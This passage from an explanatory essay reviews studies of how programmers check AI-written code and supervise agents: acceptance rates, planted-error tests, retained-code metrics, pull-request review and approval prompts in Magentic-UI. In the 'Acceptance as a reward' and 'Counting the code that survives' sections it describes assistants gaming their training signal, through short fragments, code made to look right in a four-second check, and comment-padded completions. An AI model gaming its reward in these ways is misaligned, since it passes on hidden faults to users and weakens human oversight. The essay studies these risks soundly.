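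Randomised tests avoid most of these problems. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues compared users of JetBrains code editors with and without a filter in three programming languages. The filter raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48% in relative terms, but the share of users' code that came from the assistant fell by 10% to 14%. Each group had only 62 to 151 users, and none of the falls was statistically significant on its own, although the share fell in all three languages. CDHF's recalculated figures similarly show a higher acceptance rate and fewer accepted suggestions.

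JetBrains also tested a model that decides whether to generate a suggestion, on about 3,500 Kotlin users who already had the other filter. It blocked around 20% of requests, but the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues attribute the difference to users changing how they worked, which created more occasions for suggestions. A retrospective test like the one for CDHF cannot detect such changes. The acceptance rate rose by 2.7%, and the share of code from the assistant fell by 2.4%.

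Copilot's developers now let the model suggest nothing. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by Microsoft teams, describes a single model that can complete a line, correct nearby code, propose changes elsewhere or return no edit. When choosing training data, the developers found that tolerating no suggestion in ambiguous cases produced models that performed better with real users.

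Changing the editor so that ignored suggestions didn't reappear in another form cut the number that users dismissed by 22.4%, with the model unchanged. Replacing the previous pair of models with the unified one, along with changes to the editor, cut dismissals by 10.1%, though this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the same experiment, the number of accepted characters still in the code after 30 seconds and after five minutes fell slightly, but by too little to rule out chance.

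## What the findings imply for human checking of AI-written code

Mozannar and colleagues measured how long programmers spent checking Copilot's code, but not how well they checked it. They also did not study overreliance, which means trusting a tool more than its accuracy justifies. Their claim about acceptance is only that the acceptance rate overstates how useful suggestions are, because programmers sometimes defer thought, accepting a suggestion before they have fully checked it.

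The 21 sessions only partly support the stronger conclusion that accepting AI-written code is weak evidence of having checked it. Participants deferred thought about only a minority of the suggestions they accepted, so most acceptances probably followed at least a quick look. But that look averaged only about four seconds, and nobody tested whether it was long enough to catch a mistake. One participant worried that bugs could "sneak-in and go unnoticed", but the researchers did not set out to count them.

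### Accepting code that is wrong

Programmers sometimes have good reason to accept code they know is wrong. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2022), which Bansal co-wrote, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues asked 49 professional programmers to judge short Python programs written by five language models. Each participant saw a problem, a correct solution and a model's attempt, then rated how useful the attempt would be as a starting point and how much work it would take to fix.

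The researchers analysed ratings from 46 participants. Participants rated 90 (42%) of the 213 attempts that failed their tests at least "somewhat useful". They gave that rating to all but two of the 77 attempts that passed. Usefulness correlated more strongly with the expected effort of fixing the code (r = 0.94) than with perceived accuracy (r = 0.87). One program for counting even and odd numbers failed its tests but needed only a short addition to take the absolute value.

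The 42% probably doesn't carry over to everyday programming. Dibia and colleagues deliberately included many problems where an attempt failed its tests but closely resembled the correct solution, or passed them but looked quite different. Their participants could also see the correct solution. Someone using Copilot has nothing to compare the code with and may not notice that it is only nearly right. Still, the ratings show that a programmer who accepts a suggestion may just as easily believe they can fix it as believe it is correct.

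### Planting errors to see who notices

Planting mistakes is a more direct way to test whether programmers check AI-written code. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *To Tab or Not to Tab* with students in an introductory Java course at Temple University. Their assistant, Clover, worked like Copilot but suggested one line at a time. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as a line that decreased a counter the student needed to increase. The students didn't know about these "attention checks", and they failed one if they accepted the line without immediately changing or deleting it.

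Among the 55 students analysed, those who pressed tab to accept a larger share of suggestions tended to fail a larger share of the checks. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean the students ranked in exactly the same order on both measures.

Part of the correlation between accepting suggestions and failing checks is built into the measure, because a student can only fail a check by accepting something. A student who accepted a random 60% of suggestions would fail about 60% of the checks, and one who accepted nothing would fail none. Comparing how often each student accepted planted errors and ordinary suggestions would be more informative. Someone who accepts 80% of ordinary lines and 5% of planted ones is reading them, even if their overall acceptance rate is high. The correlation is still evidence against the idea that frequent accepters were simply good at recognising correct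 code, since students who rejected every planted error would have failed no checks, whatever their acceptance rate.

Clover also counted a student as failing if they accepted a wrong line and repaired it a few minutes later, which is the deferred checking that Mozannar and colleagues observed. This may be one reason why failing checks correlated only weakly with passing the task's tests. The correlation was −0.17, which could easily be chance with 55 students. Students could still find a planted error by running their code, and they ran it about 15 times on average. The students were beginners working on a single problem, and experienced programmers may read suggestions differently.

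### Acceptance as a reward

Developers of code assistants can use acceptance to decide what the assistant produces, as well as to measure its performance. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar and colleagues considered a simple version, in which the assistant generates several suggestions and shows the one with the highest predicted chance of acceptance. They suspected that this would favour fragments over complete solutions.

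The first line of a function is more likely to be acceptable than the whole function because it contains less that could be wrong. Suppose each line of a seven-line function has an independent 90% chance of being what the programmer wants. The first line is then acceptable 90% of the time, but all seven are acceptable only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). An assistant that ranks suggestions by their chance of acceptance will show the first line. But showing the whole function would give the programmer an average of 3.3 accepted lines rather than 0.9, even if they rejected any function with a single flaw.

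To test their suspicion, the researchers trained a model to predict from the text of a prompt and a suggestion whether a programmer would accept the suggestion. They then cut off the correct solution to each of the 164 HumanEval problems after every token (a word or part of a word), and the model scored every fragment, including the full solution. When the prompt contained only the problem description, the highest-scoring fragment was about equally likely to be any length. When the prompt also contained the first one to three lines of the solution, the highest-scoring fragment was among the shortest fifth in more than 60 problems, compared with about 33 expected by chance. In at least 40 problems, it was the first token alone.

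Every fragment came from a correct solution, so the longer ones were no more likely to contain a mistake, and the model's preference for short fragments must have come from the logs or from the way it represented text. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions, leaving the model little data on long ones, and that the numerical summaries of text the model used may have been biased. No programmer saw the fragments, so the experiment only shows which fragments such a model would select. The researchers' acceptance models also did not always favour the shortest text, since the one behind their CDHF filter gave single punctuation marks some of its lowest scores.

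Mozannar and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A model trained on programmers' acceptances could learn to make short suggestions, which is a fairly harmless example. If programmers look at code for four seconds before accepting it, the model could also learn to write code that looks right in a four-second check. The experiment did not test for this.

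### Counting the code that survives

Mozannar and colleagues propose that a better measure than acceptance is the share of accepted suggestions still in the code after a set time, such as ten minutes. This would exclude code that a programmer accepts in order to read it and then deletes.

GitHub has since moved in this direction. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, published in 2025, the company first optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also optimises for "accepted and retained characters", the amount of suggested text that programmers accept and keep. A new model raised this figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. During training, an early version overcorrected by writing long completions padded with comments, so GitHub penalised unnecessary comments. For Copilot's separate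 "next edit" model, which suggests changes to existing code, GitHub still reported how often programmers accepted suggestions, along with how often suggestions appeared and were hidden, but gave no figure for retained code.

The survival rate, the share of accepted suggestions that stay in the code, is a better measure of usefulness than the acceptance rate, but it can be a worse measure of checking. A high survival rate is reassuring only if someone has read the code. For example, if two programmers each accept ten suggestions, two of them faulty, the one who reads them all and deletes the faulty two has a survival rate of 80%, while the one who reads none and keeps them all has a survival rate of 100%.

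### Pointing programmers to likely errors

If programmers can give each suggestion only a few seconds, an assistant might help by showing them where to look. Helena Vasconcelos, Bansal, Fourney and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*. They had 30 programmers correct flawed solutions that OpenAI's Codex had written in June 2022, and compared plain code with two kinds of highlighting. One marked the tokens Codex had given the lowest probability, and the other marked the tokens programmers were most likely to edit.

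Programmers finished faster and made more targeted changes when the tokens they were likely to edit were highlighted, but highlighting low-probability tokens gave no benefit over plain code. A function can have many acceptable names, so a language model gives each one a low probability even though none is an error. The model can also give wrong code a high probability. In one example, the low-probability highlight fell on a harmless function name, while the edit highlight fell on a 1 that should have been −1.

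The successful highlights relied on information that a real assistant would lack. To produce them, the researchers first had other programmers, six for each problem, correct the same solutions, and recorded which tokens they changed. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a general version could learn what to highlight from usage logs. But logs only contain the errors that programmers noticed, so if programmers routinely missed a certain kind of flaw, the assistant would learn not to highlight it.

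### Reviewing finished work

In 2022, programmers judged AI-suggested code a line or a function at a time, while they still had the surrounding program in mind. Coding agents now write whole features, and a person may not look closely until the work is finished. In many companies, that review happens in a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague checks before it joins the shared code. Reviewers can run finished work and see how the parts fit together, which programmers couldn't do with an incomplete line. But reviewers have to work out what the code is for and why it was written that way, and they can approve all of it with a single click.

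*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached it after ten months, by which time about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written.

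| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that humans approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

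The rollout was not randomised. After controlling for changes that affected everyone in a given month, the researchers attribute about a 1.5-fold increase in each developer's pull requests to AI, rather than the full doubling.

Human reviewers fell behind even though they did no less work. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. Based on these figures and the table, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with code because an AI wrote it. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review. The AI-written ones also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

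An approval without a comment is as ambiguous as pressing tab to accept a suggestion. The reviewer may have read every line and found nothing to say, or may not have opened the file. The typical reviewer gave about twice as many of these approvals as before, while the number of reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. Reviewers seem to have read less carefully, but the records can't prove it.

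Even so, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sharp rise in obviously broken code, because developers usually notice when a change breaks the product, and reverting it is often the quickest fix. If human review had been the main safeguard against such failures, reverts should have risen as it declined. Perhaps AI reviewers caught as much as people had, AI-written code had fewer serious faults, or human review had never caught many of these failures.

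Reverts are a much weaker measure of problems that are harder to notice. Someone has to notice a fault before they can revert the change that caused it, and a security flaw or a wrong calculation in a rarely used report may go unnoticed for years. Developers may also repair a faulty change with another pull request instead of reverting it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold at this company, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests by the same estimate, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones. They found no sign that developers were quickly repairing their own AI-written code, though they describe that check as coarse. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but that they cannot rule out harm that appears more slowly.

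People may also stop understanding their own code. Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, gave 18 programmers an agent that offered help and edited code without waiting for a request. It made them more efficient than an assistant that only answered prompts, but some felt they had lost track of how the code worked and worried about maintaining it. A reviewer who doesn't understand the existing code will find it harder to judge the next change to it.

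### When an agent asks for approval

Bansal, Mozannar and Fourney later worked on how people can supervise an agent without watching it all the time. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The user can edit its plan before it starts, take over at any point, and inspect its steps and screenshots afterwards.

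The agent also asks permission before certain actions. Its developers sorted actions into those that are never, always or sometimes irreversible. The agent scrolls a page without asking, because scrolling is never irreversible, but it asks before uploading a file, which always is. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a language model judges whether each click needs approval. As with Copilot's suggestions, the developers had to decide when an interruption was worth a person's time. They note that they had no reliable signal for when the agent should ask its user for help, and they settled this by trying the system out.

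In a simulation, help from a user raised an AI agent's accuracy on 162 test questions from 30.3% to 51.9%. A second language model played the user. It had a human-written plan for each question and, unlike a person, did not get bored or distracted. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. The simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent had none.

Real users were less consistent. Twelve people spent an hour with Magentic-UI and supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. One reviewed the code and every screenshot, while others investigated only when a result looked wrong. Participants generally wanted to approve payments, but six thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart. One said that watching the agent constantly "defeats the whole purpose", and several preferred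 to let it work in the background.

Requiring users to approve irreversible actions protects against a mistaken purchase, but not a wrong answer. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website, and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Reading the wrong page does no irreversible harm, so the agent had no reason to ask for approval. A log of the session would show that the participant accepted the answer, but not that they doubted it.
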